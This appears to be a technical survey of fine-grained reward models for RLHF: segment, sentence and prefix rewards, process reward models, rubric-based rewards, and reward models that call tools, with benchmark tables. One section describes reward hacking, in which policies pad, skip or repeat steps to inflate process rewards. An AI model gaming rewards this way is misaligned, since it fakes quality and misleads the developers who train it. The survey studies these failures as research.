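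The method depends heavily on the normalisation. The AlpacaEval score was 19.6 without any normalisation and 17.3 with one mean and standard deviation for all segments, which was below the starting model. Part of the problem may be that the reward model learns from the average of the segment scores while PPO maximises their sum, so if typical segments score above zero, adding segments raises the total reward. But using a single global mean should also remove most of that incentive, and the score was no better. Yin and colleagues attribute the problem to how scores vary with position.

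Putting each segment's reward on one token, instead of spreading it out, raised the ArenaHard score from 34.0 to 39.1 but lowered the AlpacaEval score to 26.0, with answers of 2,666 characters. The ArenaHard score was not adjusted for length, so the gain may mostly reflect longer answers.

Yin and colleagues did not train a DPO policy for comparison. Their method improved Phi-3-mini, which had already gone through DPO, but this doesn't show what further DPO on the new pairs would have achieved.

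### Sentences with learned weights

In *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) assign rewards to whole sentences. A separate small model splits the response into sentences, because punctuation rules fail too often on code and decimals. As in Wu and colleagues' toxicity experiment, the reward for a sentence is the change it makes to the running score, $R_i - R_{i-1}$, where $R_i$ is the score after sentence $i$.

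With equal weights, the intermediate scores would cancel as they did there, leaving an ordinary whole-response reward model. Qiu and colleagues avoid this by learning the weights with an attention mechanism, which compares the text up to each sentence with the complete response. Rearranging the weighted sum shows what this does:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i (R_i - R_{i-1}) = w_n R_n + \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} (w_i - w_{i+1}) R_i - w_1 R_0$$

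An intermediate score now affects the loss, but only to the extent that neighbouring weights differ. The weights come from the same preference labels as the scores, so they may not match a person's view of which sentences mattered.

The reward model was Llama-3.1-8B, with 64,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback. It beat a whole-response model trained on the same data by 2.7 points on RewardBench, and in best-of-32 sampling it beat both the whole-response and token-level models by more than 5 points. For policy training, Qiu and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and REINFORCE++, an algorithm with PPO's clipping but no value model. DeepSeek-V3 then compared the resulting policies on AlpacaEval prompts:

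| Sentence rewards compared with | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 79.1% | 62.0% |
| Whole-response reward | 58.5% | 51.4% |
| Token rewards | 53.4% | 62.8% |
| Sentence rewards taken from a whole-response model | 76.5% | 59.5% |
| The sentence model's total, given once at the end | 55.8% | 53.4% |

The advantage over whole-response training nearly vanishes after the correction for length. With 805 prompts, chance alone moves a win rate by nearly 2 points, so 51.4% is consistent with no difference. The advantage over token rewards grows after the correction, which suggests that the token-trained policy wrote longer answers. The density result (last row) points in the same direction as the segment result, but the margin is small. The fourth row confirms that an ordinary reward model's scores are unreliable partway through a response.

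Qiu and colleagues did not compare their method with DPO either. Sentence detection also slows training, and a larger detector added 19.7% to the training time for almost no benefit.

### A score for every prefix

Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, divides credit among tokens using temporally coherent reward modelling (TCRM), in which the score at any token should equal the expected final score given the text so far. If three quarters of the ways to finish a half-written answer would score 2 and the rest −2, the score at that point should be 1. Each token's credit is the change it makes to this expected score.

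TCRM needs no new labels or layers. It adds two penalties to the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$L_{\text{ahead}} = \sum_{k<K} \big(r(y_{\le k}) - \text{sg}[r(y)]\big)^2, \qquad L_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(r(y_{\le k-1}) - \text{sg}[r(y_{\le k})]\big)^2$$

The first pulls each intermediate score toward the final one, and the second pulls it toward the score one token later. The operator sg makes training treat the target as a fixed number, so the final score isn't pulled toward the intermediate ones. Squared error leads to an expectation because, among all constant guesses for a random quantity, the mean has the smallest average squared error.

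Nikulkov trained reward models on 90% of an 80,000-pair preference dataset and tested them on the rest. Besides an ordinary reward model, the comparison included ImplicitPRM, a reward model trained with a DPO-style loss. Each cell below gives the accuracy on full responses, followed by the accuracy when the reward model sees only the first half of each:

| Base model | Ordinary reward model | ImplicitPRM | TCRM |
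|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9% / 48.0% | 78.2% / 73.6% | 84.2% / 63.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3% / 52.0% | 83.0% / 77.8% | 90.4% / 74.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% / 51.1% | 84.4% / 79.8% | 92.5% / 84.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% / 60.1% | 82.6% / 78.3% | 93.6% / 88.9% |

An ordinary reward model's accuracy is close to chance halfway through a response, which fits the failures in the two earlier studies. TCRM fixed much of this without lowering final accuracy. The abstract gives the improvement as 50% to 88.9%, but the model that reached 88.9% had a baseline of 60.1%. On RewardBench 2, TCRM scored higher than the ordinary model at 32 billion parameters (74.4 against 73.4) but lower at 14 billion (71.1 against 72.2).

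In one example, the response listed the first ten Fibonacci numbers but had 10 in place of 8. The TCRM score dropped sharply at the wrong number and partly recovered over the correct ones after it. The scores are only approximate expectations, however. They often jump at the final token, and their errors are correlated with the scores, which shows that the model doesn't use all the available information.

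Like TCRM, PPO's value model has to predict the expected final reward given the text so far, as long as the only reward arrives at the end. The two penalties match the two standard ways to train a value model, Monte Carlo and temporal-difference learning. TCRM can therefore serve as both the reward model and the value model. Nikulkov tested this with Llama 3.1 8B as the policy on eight H100 GPUs. Using a frozen TCRM for both roles reduced peak memory from 75.1 to 54.8 GB (27%) and the time per step from 66.4 to 54.1 seconds (19%). The policy's KL divergence from its reference was also 26% lower, with comparable scores from a separate reward model.

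A second version kept the memory saving but trained a small adapter for the value predictions, and it took 2% longer per step than ordinary PPO. In a direct comparison of answers to 1,000 prompts, Gemini 3 Pro preferred this version's policy on 33.7% and the ordinary PPO policy on 34.3%, with the rest tied or dependent on the order of presentation. The version that saved time was not compared this way, so the evidence that it loses no quality comes only from reward model scores.

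In these runs, the policy still received one reward at the last token, and the intermediate scores served only as value predictions. Nikulkov left training on the token-level credits to future work. He compared TCRM with a DPO-style reward model but not with a policy trained by DPO.

### Process reward models for mathematics

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, usually in mathematics, and learns from labels on those steps. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of label. Correctness labels mark whether a step is valid, as in PRM800K, which human annotators labelled. Value labels estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from that step. For example, if a developer samples eight continuations from a step and six end correctly, the label is 0.75. A step that restates the problem is correct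 but has little effect on the chance of reaching the right answer. TCRM's intermediate scores are also value estimates, but they predict a preference score and need no extra sampling.

Step labels are still much better for finding mistakes when the labels are good. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can locate the first wrong step in a solution, Nikulkov reports these averages of F1, a measure that combines accuracy on flawed and on correct solutions:

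| Reward model | Labels | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Steps | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Steps | 73.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | Steps | 42.1 |
| RLHFlow-Llama3.1-8B-PRM-Mistral | Steps | 28.4 |
| TCRM, Llama 3.1 8B | Final answers in mathematics | 44.9 |
| ImplicitPRM, Llama 3.1 8B | Final answers in mathematics | 43.2 |
| TCRM, Llama 3.1 8B | General preference pairs | 23.7 |

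TCRM beat some of the step-labelled models, though not the best ones, which differ from it in base model as well as labels. The last row, which matters more for RLHF, shows that the same method trained on ordinary preferences was poor at finding mathematical errors, so a reward model that assigns credit sensibly in chat may not do so elsewhere.

In their survey, Liu and colleagues find that process reward models are often better at choosing among solutions and guiding a search than outcome reward models, which score only the complete solution. The case for process rewards is weaker in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards sometimes work better because step scores are noisy and policies learn to exploit them. By 2026 researchers had extended process rewards to web search, tool use and software agents, and one method, uPRM, trains without step labels or answer checks.

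### Repetition, padding and other exploits

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a process reward model may reward steps that merely look plausible. If it does, the policy learns to sound right while becoming less reliable. Each scored part is another place where the reward model can be wrong, and *Reward Under Attack* (2026) notes that researchers have studied these weaknesses far less in process reward models than in outcome reward models.

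The exploits often follow from how the step rewards add up. If every acceptable step earns 0.9, three steps earn 2.7 and ten earn 9, so the policy can raise its reward by adding unnecessary steps. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a step is correct, a step with probability 0.9 lowers the total by about 0.1, so the policy can raise its reward by skipping steps. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports both too many steps and too few. When the average step score made up 40% of the reward, the number of steps grew steadily during training, perhaps because easy extra steps raise the average. When the method divided step rewards by the number of steps, solutions shrank to a single step.

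Repetition is another common result. In *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), rewards rose quickly in hacked runs while the text became repetitive and task performance fell. Training stayed stable with a method that ties each step's reward to the final outcome. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a similar failure in a generative reward model trained to write critiques like those of human annotators. Late in training, the model repeated identical critiques, so the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell.

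The preference-based designs differ in how easily a policy could gain reward by repeating itself. When each part's reward is the unweighted change in one running score, repeating a sentence five times earns nothing extra unless the final score also rises. When segments are scored independently, a policy could collect reward for every repeat. Yin and colleagues give an encouraging example, in which an answer about earthquakes repeats its last sentence. The segment model gave the repeats low scores, while the token-level model still rewarded some of their tokens. But one example can't rule out that a policy trained for longer would find a phrase that the segment model scores highly every time.

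In mathematics, developers increasingly use the final answer to check step rewards. Among the methods Liu and colleagues survey, Posterior-GRPO adds a process reward only when the generated code is correct, and PURE takes the lowest step score instead of the sum, so extra steps cannot raise the reward. Taking the minimum would also work for chat, but most chat prompts have no answer key, so only another learned reward model can check the whole response.

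## Rewards scored against written criteria

Even without an answer key, someone who knows the subject can usually list what a good answer should contain. A rubric is such a list, often written for a single prompt. A general-purpose language model checks each response against the rubric, so a developer can change the criteria by editing text. Fine-Grained RLHF, by contrast, needed new annotations and a new reward model for each kind of error.

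### From verdicts to a reward

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation*, state a common form of the reward. Criterion $j$ has a weight $w_j$, which is positive for a merit and negative for a fault. The judge returns $z_j = 1$ if the response fits the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_{j:\, w_j > 0} w_j}$$

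A response with every merit and no fault therefore earns 1, however many criteria the rubric has.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, print a rubric for a medical question that makes a good example. A patient who weighs 65 kilograms has dangerously acidic blood, and the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The table applies four of the seven criteria, slightly reworded, to three invented responses:

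| Criterion | Weight | Calculates 780 mEq and recommends all of it | Recommends 150 mEq and explains why, with no calculation | Calculates 780 mEq, recommends 150 and explains why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Recommends the full amount without mentioning the risks | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
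| Reward | | (5 − 1)/14 = 0.29 | 9/14 = 0.64 | 14/14 = 1 |

The response that could harm the patient still earns 0.29, because the penalty is only a fifth of the credit for the arithmetic.

The wording of a penalty also has to match its sign. One of the science rubrics gives a weight of −1 to the criterion that the answer must not make a certain mistake. A judge that took this literally would mark an answer that avoids the mistake as meeting the criterion, and the formula above would deduct a point. In their training runs, Gunjal and colleagues avoid this by phrasing such criteria positively, giving them positive weights and dividing by the sum of all the weights.

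### Rubrics for medicine and science

Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o and o3-mini write rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, with an average of 7.5 criteria each. They gave both models a reference answer to each question as a substitute for expert advice. They then trained the policy, Qwen2.5-7B, using GRPO with 16 responses per prompt, and a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, judged the responses.

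They turned the verdicts into rewards in two ways. In the explicit version, the judge checks each criterion and a formula adds up the results. In the implicit version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the response one rating from 1 to 10. For comparison, they trained policies on ratings from a judge that saw no rubric, and on ratings from a judge that saw the reference answer instead. They tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a set of health questions with criteria written by clinicians, and the science policies on GPQA-Diamond, a hard multiple-choice test:

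| Reward | HealthBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 8.2 | 30.3 |
| One rating, no rubric | 24.9 | 34.1 |
| One rating, with the reference answer | 31.6 | 37.8 |
| Same generic rubric for every prompt, explicit | 24.7 | 34.9 |
| o3-mini rubrics, explicit | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4o rubrics, explicit | 29.8 | 30.3 |
| o3-mini rubrics, implicit | 31.1 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4o rubrics, implicit | 31.9 | 36.6 |

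The best rubric reward beat the plain rating by 28% in medicine and 13% in science. In the later conference version, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported maximum gains of 31% and 7%. These gains are relative, and at these scores 7% is only two or three points. The science scores also varied between repeated evaluations, with standard deviations of 1 to 5 points, so the evidence for medicine is much stronger. However, HealthBench, the medical benchmark, suits the method because it also scores answers against rubrics.

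Much of the medical gain probably came from the reference answers. A judge that compared each response with the reference did almost as well as the best rubric reward (31.6 against 31.9), whereas the plain judge worked without references. In a separate set of runs, the policy scored 35.9 on HealthBench when o3-mini saw the references while writing the rubrics, and 32.4 when it did not.

The summing formula did worse than letting the judge weigh the criteria itself, and in science both explicit runs with prompt-specific rubrics scored lower than the plain rating. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a judge can adapt the weighting to each prompt better than a fixed formula can. However, when the judge does the weighing, a developer can no longer see how much each criterion contributed to the reward. The weights seem to matter little, since rubrics without importance labels led to a slightly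 higher score than complete rubrics in a further comparison (38.8 against 37.2). Removing the criteria about common mistakes made no difference, but keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9.

Rubrics helped most when the judge was weak. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the policy scored 26.7 with rubrics and 22.0 without them. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the scores were 27.9 and 25.3. Spelling out what to look for evidently makes up for some of the knowledge a small judge lacks.

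None of the baselines was a reward model trained on preferences, so these results don't show whether rubrics beat the scalar models in the earlier sections. Zhang and colleagues later ran the method on newer policies and seven benchmarks. It raised Qwen3-4B's average from 45.4 to 59.4, but nearly half of the increase came from one psychology benchmark, where the score rose from 31.4 to 77.4.

### Criteria that every response meets

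A criterion stops affecting training once every response in the group meets it. If the policy always applies the bicarbonate formula, for example, all 16 responses receive the same five points for it, and these cancel out when GRPO subtracts the group's average.

*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces such criteria during training. After the judge scores a group of responses, the method finds the criteria on which every response received full marks. GPT-5.4 compares the responses, looks for differences in quality that the rest of the rubric doesn't cover, and writes replacements for some of these criteria. The judge then scores the same responses on the new criteria, and the method updates the policy with the revised rewards. All other criteria and scores stay the same. This includes criteria that every response fails, because they may describe requirements the policy has yet to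 learn.

The test task was writing scripts for animated and live-action videos, with Qwen3-4B-Instruct as the policy. GPT-5.4 graded scripts for 596 new requests on twelve fixed measures, and the reinforcement learning results are averages over four training runs:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 63.7 |
| Fixed rubric for each request | 72.0 |
| Fixed rubric shared by all requests for a video type | 72.8 |
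| Replacement criteria that reward merits | 74.0 |
| Replacement criteria of both kinds | 74.6 |
| Replacement criteria that target flaws | 75.8 |

The best version beat fixed rubrics for each request by 3.8 points, but beat the simpler shared rubrics by only 3.0. Criteria that targeted flaws were the most likely to make the scores differ again. They also let the policy fix a flaw in any way that suits the script, whereas a criterion that rewards a merit can steer every script toward the same feature.

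Changing a rubric during training doesn't always help. Tian and colleagues adapted two earlier methods that also update rubrics, and both did worse than the corresponding fixed rubrics. GPT-5.4 wrote the original and replacement criteria and assigned the final grades, so the policy may have learned GPT-5.4's preferences in particular. However, people who compared scripts blind also preferred the new method.

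Zhang and colleagues go further by relaxing criteria that no response meets, so that partial progress earns some reward. With Qwen3-4B, their method scored 2.5 points higher on average than fixed rubrics. Some of that gain may come from another part of the method, in which the policy learns from answers it wrote while it could see the rubric.

Adding criteria may not be enough if the scoring rule is at fault. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRS*, give the example of a response with made-up statistics. If the judge scores every criterion on a continuous scale, the response's total can stay high even with an added criterion about evidence. A separate penalty for unsupported claims would lower the total more reliably. *EvoRS* therefore revises the scoring and combination rules during training, as well as the criteria.

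### Different responses with the same total

Weighted sums can also give the same reward to responses that the judge scored differently on individual criteria. In the medical example, a response that only does the calculation earns 5/14, and so does one that only recommends the safe dose. If these are the only two responses in the group, their rewards give GRPO no training signal, although a doctor would much prefer the second.

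Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MatrixReward*, keep the results for each criterion separate for longer. The judge compares every pair of responses on every criterion, which gives each response a win rate per criterion. The method raises the weight of criteria that separate the current responses well and lowers the weight of those that largely repeat one another, then blends these weights with the original ones. Finally, it builds two imaginary responses from the weighted win rates, one with the best value in the group on every criterion and one with the worst. If a response lies at distance $D^+$ from the best profile and $D^-$ from the worst, its reward is

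$$r = \frac{D^-}{D^+ + D^-}$$

Suppose there are two responses and three criteria with final weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Response A wins on the first criterion and B wins on the other two, so both have a weighted sum of 0.5. The best profile is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the worst is (0, 0, 0). A is 0.5 from the worst and $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.36$ from the best, so its reward is 0.58. B's distances are reversed, so its reward is 0.42. Squaring the differences favors the response that does well on one heavily weighted criterion.

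This doesn't break every tie. The calculation and the safe dose both have a weight of 5, so in a group of two, those responses would still get equal scores. To separate them, someone would have to decide that the dose matters more.

The experiments used Qwen3-8B as the policy, three to five criteria per prompt and four benchmarks of open-ended answers. The averages show how much each change contributed:

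| What the judge scores | How the reward is formed | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Each response alone | Weighted sum | 54.8 |
| Each response alone | Distances | 57.9 |
| Pairs of responses | Weighted sum | 59.8 |
| Pairs of responses | Distances | 63.0 |

Every row except the first also uses the adjusted weights. Replacing the weighted sum with distances added about 3 points, and judging responses in pairs added about 5. The strongest competing method, which also compares responses in pairs, averaged 61.8, so the lead over existing work was 1.2 points.

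Eight responses make 28 pairs, so with five criteria the judge gives 140 verdicts per prompt instead of 40. Shen and colleagues also asked for all the verdicts on a pair at once, which took 28 requests and still averaged 62.2.

The same model judged both the training responses and the benchmarks. Compared with ordinary GRPO, the AlpacaEval score rose from 63.9 to 85.4 and the ArenaHard score from 33.1 to 41.2, while scores on the other two benchmarks rose by less than 2 points each. AlpacaEval and ArenaHard also compare answers in pairs, so the policy may partly have learned to produce answers that this judge rates highly in pairwise comparisons. Using a different judge for the benchmarks would have made a better test.

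### Tracing a failure to its tokens

A rubric reward is usually still one number per response, and GRPO applies the resulting advantage equally to every token, whether it belongs to working code or to a broken button. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the rubric to find which part of the response is responsible for the score.

Their policy writes interactive web applications, and people wrote the functional criteria with help from language models. An application that is badly formatted or has errors in its source code earns 0, and one that would fail when run earns 0.1. Otherwise the reward is

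$$R = 0.2 + 0.8\,(1 - P)$$

where $P$ is the sum of the penalties for unmet criteria, capped just below 1. For each unmet criterion, the system also identifies the code that probably caused the failure, such as the function that responds to a click, and then adds related code, such as the functions it calls.

If a response scores below its group's average, tokens in the suspect code get a weight of 3, tokens in related code get 1.5, and all others get 1. An advantage of −0.5 thus becomes −1.5 for the suspect code and stays at −0.5 for unrelated code. If the response scores above average, tokens in the suspect and related code get a weight of 1 and all others get 1.2, because tripling the weight of the suspect code would reinforce the bug.

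This is more limited than the separate rewards for clauses and sentences in Fine-Grained RLHF. The weights change the strength of an update but never its direction, so training still makes bugs in a good application more likely and good code in a poor one less likely.

Training raised the pass rate on MiniAppBench by 14.4 points over the supervised starting model, to 41.25%, and the score on ArtifactsBench by 4.5 points, to 76.19. These gains come from the whole system, including the staged reward and the criteria, so they don't measure the benefit of the token weights alone. The approach suits code better than prose, because a broken button can usually be traced to particular lines, while an unconvincing essay may not be.

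### Prompted judges and a judge trained on written critiques

In the methods of Gunjal, Tian and Shen and their colleagues, only the policy is trained. Prompted language models write the criteria and the verdicts, and MatrixReward calculates its weights. Developers don't have to collect preferences or train a reward model, but the judge's blind spots stay the same throughout training unless the developer changes the prompt or the model.

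*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* describes a way to train the judge itself. Rewarding the judge only for correct choices would also reward spurious correctness, meaning the right verdict for a bad reason. On pairs from HelpSteer3, a preference dataset that includes people's written critiques, even Gemini 2.5 Pro combined a correct choice with a flawed critique 26% of the time, and one 7-billion-parameter judge did so 44% of the time.

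The team at Alibaba therefore gave the judge an extra reward when its critique made the same main points as the human one. The team prompts GPT-5 mini to extract the main points from both critiques and measure their overlap. A wrong choice earns 0, a correct one earns 1, and a correct choice with enough overlap earns a bonus. Because few datasets include human critiques, the team also trains a second model to predict this reward on other preference pairs, and keeps updating it as the judge trains.

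The team then trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy for 100 steps with this judge and, separately, with a judge trained only on correct choices. Averaged over four evaluating models, the policy from the critique-trained judge won 52.33% of direct comparisons on ArenaHard prompts and the other won 39.41%, a difference of 12.92 points. Its answers were also shorter, so padding doesn't explain the result. The size of the advantage is less certain because it varied by evaluator, from 23 points with Gemini 3 Pro to between 5 and 6 with Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.5.

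The judge's own accuracy improved much less. The paper reports an average of 64.8% over seven benchmarks for the 7-billion-parameter judge, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%. The same judge without the critique reward averaged 61.6%. The policy was thus clearly better even though the judge's accuracy rose by less than 2 points, which fits the earlier evidence that a judge's reasons can affect training even when its verdicts hardly change.

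## Reward models that call tools: Themis and its successors

A judge trained on better critiques still relies only on its own parameters. It has to estimate the sums in a mathematics answer, predict what a program would print, and recall facts that may have changed since its training. In the Skywork-Reward-V2 project, human annotators' labels were far more useful when the annotators could look things up and run code. Since 2023, several groups have given reward models similar tools.

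*Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Li, Chai and colleagues, 2023) introduced Themis, an early reward model that calls tools. Themis is Vicuna-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, with an added layer that produces a scalar score. Before scoring a response, it can write requests to outside programs and read what they return.

### Themis on one arithmetic question

In one question from the paper, Karlee has 100 grapes and three fifths as many strawberries. She gives each of two friends one fifth of each fruit, and the question asks how many pieces she has left. The answer under review correctly finds that she started with 60 strawberries and has 60 grapes left. It then miscalculates 60 − (2 × 12) as 34 strawberries instead of 36, which gives a total of 94 instead of 96.

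Themis scores the answer in five stages:

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Thought | Themis writes that it needs the calculator to check the steps and the final answer |
| Action | It names the calculator and passes it the six calculations in the answer |
| Observation | The calculator reports that 60 − (2 × 12) does not equal 34 |
| Rationale | Themis writes that the calculation is wrong and that the final answer is therefore wrong too |
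| Reward | The scalar layer reads the question, the answer and everything above, and produces a score |

The score is therefore $r(x,y,c)$, where $c$ is the record of thoughts, calls, observations and reasoning. A developer can read this record to see why an answer scored badly, but it can contain mistakes. In this case, the rationale also wrongly lists the number of grapes as incorrect.

A calculator can only check the arithmetic it receives. If the answer had left out the second friend and calculated 60 − 12 = 48, every line would have passed the check, and Themis would have had to detect the mistake without the tool.

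### The training loss and the dataset

Themis has to learn when to call a tool and how to use the result, as well as which answer to prefer. Its loss therefore adds several terms to the Bradley-Terry loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} + \alpha\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{tool}(t)} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{observation}(t)}\big) + \omega\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}}\right)$$

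$T$ is the number of tool calls. The terms in brackets are next-token losses on the thoughts and calls, the tool outputs, and the rationale. With $\alpha = 0$, Themis becomes an ordinary reward model. Li and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 and used $\beta$ and $\omega$, each either 0 or 1, to switch their terms on or off. They also hid 1% of the observations at random during training so the model would learn to handle failed calls.

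The Themis dataset, TARA, has about 15,000 examples, with 13,604 for training and 1,469 for testing. Each has a question, a good answer, a bad answer and a record of tool use. The seven tools are a calculator, a code interpreter, a translator, a calendar, a weather service, Google search and Wikipedia search. An eighth task combines the calendar and the weather service, for instance by asking for the weather a given number of days after a date.

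Most of the good answers in TARA came from existing datasets or from the tools. GPT-4 wrote many of the bad answers, along with the thoughts, tool calls and rationales, while people ran the tools. Only the Google search pairs came from a dataset of human preferences. TARA therefore mostly tests whether a reward model can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Correctness is easier to define than people's preference between two acceptable answers.

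### Where the 17.7 points came from

The reported improvement of 17.7% is a difference in percentage points. It refers to how often the good answer received the higher score, compared with the same 7-billion-parameter model trained without tools:

| Task | Without tools | Themis |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 84.0% | 100.0% |
| Calculator | 94.2% | 98.1% |
| Weather | 83.5% | 100.0% |
| Code | 88.4% | 99.5% |
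| Translation | 33.7% | 90.9% |
| Wikipedia search | 92.6% | 93.3% |
| Google search | 72.4% | 64.9% |
| Calendar and weather | 81.3% | 99.3% |
| All test pairs | 75.6% | 93.3% |

The average counts every pair equally, and 300 of them came from translation. On those pairs, the ordinary reward model chose the good answer only a third of the time, much worse than guessing. Translation accounts for about two thirds of the overall gain. On the other seven tasks taken together, the gain was about 7.5 points.

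Arithmetic left little room for improvement, because the ordinary model already picked the correct answer 94% of the time. Google search lowered accuracy when one model learned all the tools. When Li and colleagues trained a separate model on only the search examples, Themis beat the ordinary model on them by 11 points. They attribute the joint model's decline to the mixed sources of the search data, which included Reddit.

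The ablations suggest that training on the rationale and observations matters most when a question needs two tools. Removing the rationale loss lowered average accuracy from 93.3% to 89.3%, but lowered accuracy on the combined calendar and weather task from 99.3% to 68.7%. Removing the observation loss lowered accuracy on that task to 73.5%. A 33-billion-parameter Themis averaged 95.2%, only 1.9 points more than the smaller model.

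Li and colleagues also trained both reward models on a mixture of TARA and ordinary preference data. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness, accuracy rose from 72.3% to 77.6% with tools. This smaller gain is probably a better estimate of what tools would add in ordinary RLHF.

Li and colleagues also trained a Vicuna-7B policy with PPO against each reward model, and people compared the results on 200 prompts in four domains. The policy trained with Themis did better in all four, especially on arithmetic and factual questions. The abstract gives its average win rate as 32%, but the main text has "+32%", so it isn't clear whether the figure is the share of wins or the margin over losses. They call this part of their work preliminary.

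### Tools without extra training

Themis needed thousands of examples of tool use. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, instead prompt existing language models to run the checks. Their system, RewardAgent, adds the results to the score of an ordinary reward model, ArmoRM:

$$r(x,y) = \lambda\, r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) + \sum_{i \in A_x} w_i\, a_i(x,y)$$

$A_x$ is the set of checks that a language model selects as relevant to the prompt, and $a_i$ is the result of check $i$. All the weights are 1 in the experiments.

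To check factual accuracy, a language model finds the claims on which two responses differ and gathers evidence about those claims only, which saves many searches. To check whether a response follows instructions, the model picks out the requirements that a program can test, such as a word limit, and writes a short Python script for each. The score for this second check is the share of these requirements that the response meets. If a script crashes, the model gets the error message and tries again.

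Peng and colleagues tested on parts of RM-Bench and JudgeBench and on IFBench, their own set of 444 pairs in which one response breaks at least one requirement. Average accuracy was 56.5% for ArmoRM alone, 45.9% for GPT-4o mini as an ordinary judge, and 72.5% for RewardAgent with GPT-4o mini carrying out the checks. The scripts helped most when the worse response broke only one requirement, with accuracy on those pairs rising from 59.5% to 78.0%.

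In that version, GPT-4o mini drew the evidence for the factual check from its own memory. Adding Google search lowered the average to 70.3%, and accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 68.2% to 60.7%. Peng and colleagues suspect that the search results contained noise and irrelevant material. With the smaller Llama 3 8B, search raised JudgeBench accuracy from 52.9% to 55.2%, though it lowered RM-Bench scores. Search may improve accuracy when a model has little stored knowledge and reduce it otherwise, but two models aren't enough to establish that.

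### TIR-Judge: learning tool use from rewards

*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces TIR-Judge, a generative reward model trained to use one tool, a Python interpreter. TIR-Judge can write some reasoning, run code, read the output and continue until it reaches a verdict. Xu and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning on about 26,000 preference pairs, so it had to learn by trial and error when code helps.

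The reward for one judgement is

$$R = R_c \times \big(0.1 + 0.9\;\mathbb{1}[R_t = 1 \text{ and } R_f = 1]\big)$$

$R_c$ is 1 if the verdict is correct, $R_f$ is 1 if the output has the required format, and $R_t$ is 1 if all the code runs without errors and the judge makes no more than three calls. A correct verdict that meets every condition gets a reward of 1, a correct verdict after a crashed script gets 0.1, and a wrong verdict gets 0. For prompts about safety and general helpfulness, the judge gets credit for its format only if it doesn't call the interpreter.

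Xu and colleagues exclude the interpreter's output from the loss so that the judge doesn't memorise it. Li and colleagues had included tool output in the loss for Themis, but most of the benefit they found came from questions that required two tools.

TIR-Judge has two versions. One starts by imitating about 10,000 successful judgements from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other, TIR-Judge-Zero, has no teacher. After a first round of reinforcement learning, it generates several judgements per prompt, and the developers keep a correct one with short reasoning or few tool calls. They fine-tune the original model on these judgements, apply reinforcement learning again and repeat the cycle. At 4 billion parameters, TIR-Judge-Zero did better than the version with a teacher on most benchmarks.

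Code prevents mistakes like the one Qwen3-8B made on a test prompt that required a letter written entirely in capitals, with at least 40 uses of the letter O. Without code, Qwen3-8B counted 23 Os in one response and 20 in the other, concluded that the response with 20 had more, and chose the wrong one. TIR-Judge, which used code, counted 58 and 60, found lower-case letters in the response with 60, and chose the other.

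The table gives accuracy when the judges compare two responses. PPE Correctness covers mathematics, science, code and checkable instructions, and CodeJudgeBench covers programming:

| Judge | PPE Correctness | IFBench | CodeJudgeBench | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, text only | 65.5 | 61.3 | 60.8 | 87.0 | 77.9 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-8B with code, no training | 65.7 | 52.5 | 54.9 | 86.2 | 77.3 | 65.9 |
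| RRM-7B, text only | 65.4 | 60.1 | 63.4 | 82.2 | 70.4 | 67.0 |
| TIR-Judge-Zero 8B | 75.7 | 68.9 | 69.3 | 89.1 | 83.7 | 72.0 |
| RRM-32B, text only | 75.3 | 60.8 | 76.3 | 91.2 | 85.4 | 76.0 |
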